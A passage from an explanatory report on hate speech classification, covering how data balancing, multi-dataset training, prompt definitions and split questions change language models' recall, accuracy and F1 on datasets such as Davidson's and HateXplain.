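Balancing the training data had a much larger effect. On Davidson's data, hateful recall rose from 22% to 82%, while accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. In a test set of 1,000 tweets, 58 of them hateful, the classifier would find about 47 of the hateful tweets instead of 13, but its total errors would rise from 88 to 248. Hateful F1 may have risen or fallen, depending on how many of the new errors were false alarms for hate. It was at most 0.36 before balancing. Afterwards it would be about 0.37 if 150 of the 248 errors were false alarms for hate, and lower if more were.

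In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a Qwen3 model trained on 36 datasets at once beat models trained on one dataset in 14 of 17 tests, but on *HateXplain* macro F1 rose by only 0.4 points. Adding data from other projects may do little to help a model separate abusive posts from hateful ones if those projects drew the line differently.

### Definitions in prompts

Adding a definition to a language model's prompt takes far less work than relabelling a dataset. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre and colleagues asked three open language models whether posts were hateful, varying the definition in the prompt. The models' answers changed with the complexity of the definition.

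Changing the definition of hate speech can change a text's label without necessarily improving it. Korre and colleagues point out that a homophobic insult to "collectivists" is hateful if the definition covers sexual orientation and political opinion, but not if it leaves them out. Melis and colleagues collected definitions that differ in similar ways. One gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech. Another, from Google's Gemini, covers attacks based on things people "can't control" and lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, but it is unclear whether poverty would count.

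Giving a language model a new definition can lower F1 even if the model follows it perfectly, because the annotators who labelled the test set followed a different one. The annotators' own guidelines would probably give the highest score, but researchers can't use those for *HateXplain* because they are unpublished. With the paraphrased definitions in *To Jev or Not?*, the language model Sol still labelled 42% of the offensive posts hateful.

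Splitting the question in two seems to have helped GPT-5.2 identify anti-immigrant comments in Hakimi and colleagues' study of German TikTok comments, although that task had no abusive class. Going by their figures, for every 1,000 comments, the split would reduce correct flags from about 148 to 133 and false alarms from about 154 to 85. F1 against the crowd's labels would rise unless the crowd had labelled more than half of the comments anti-immigrant.
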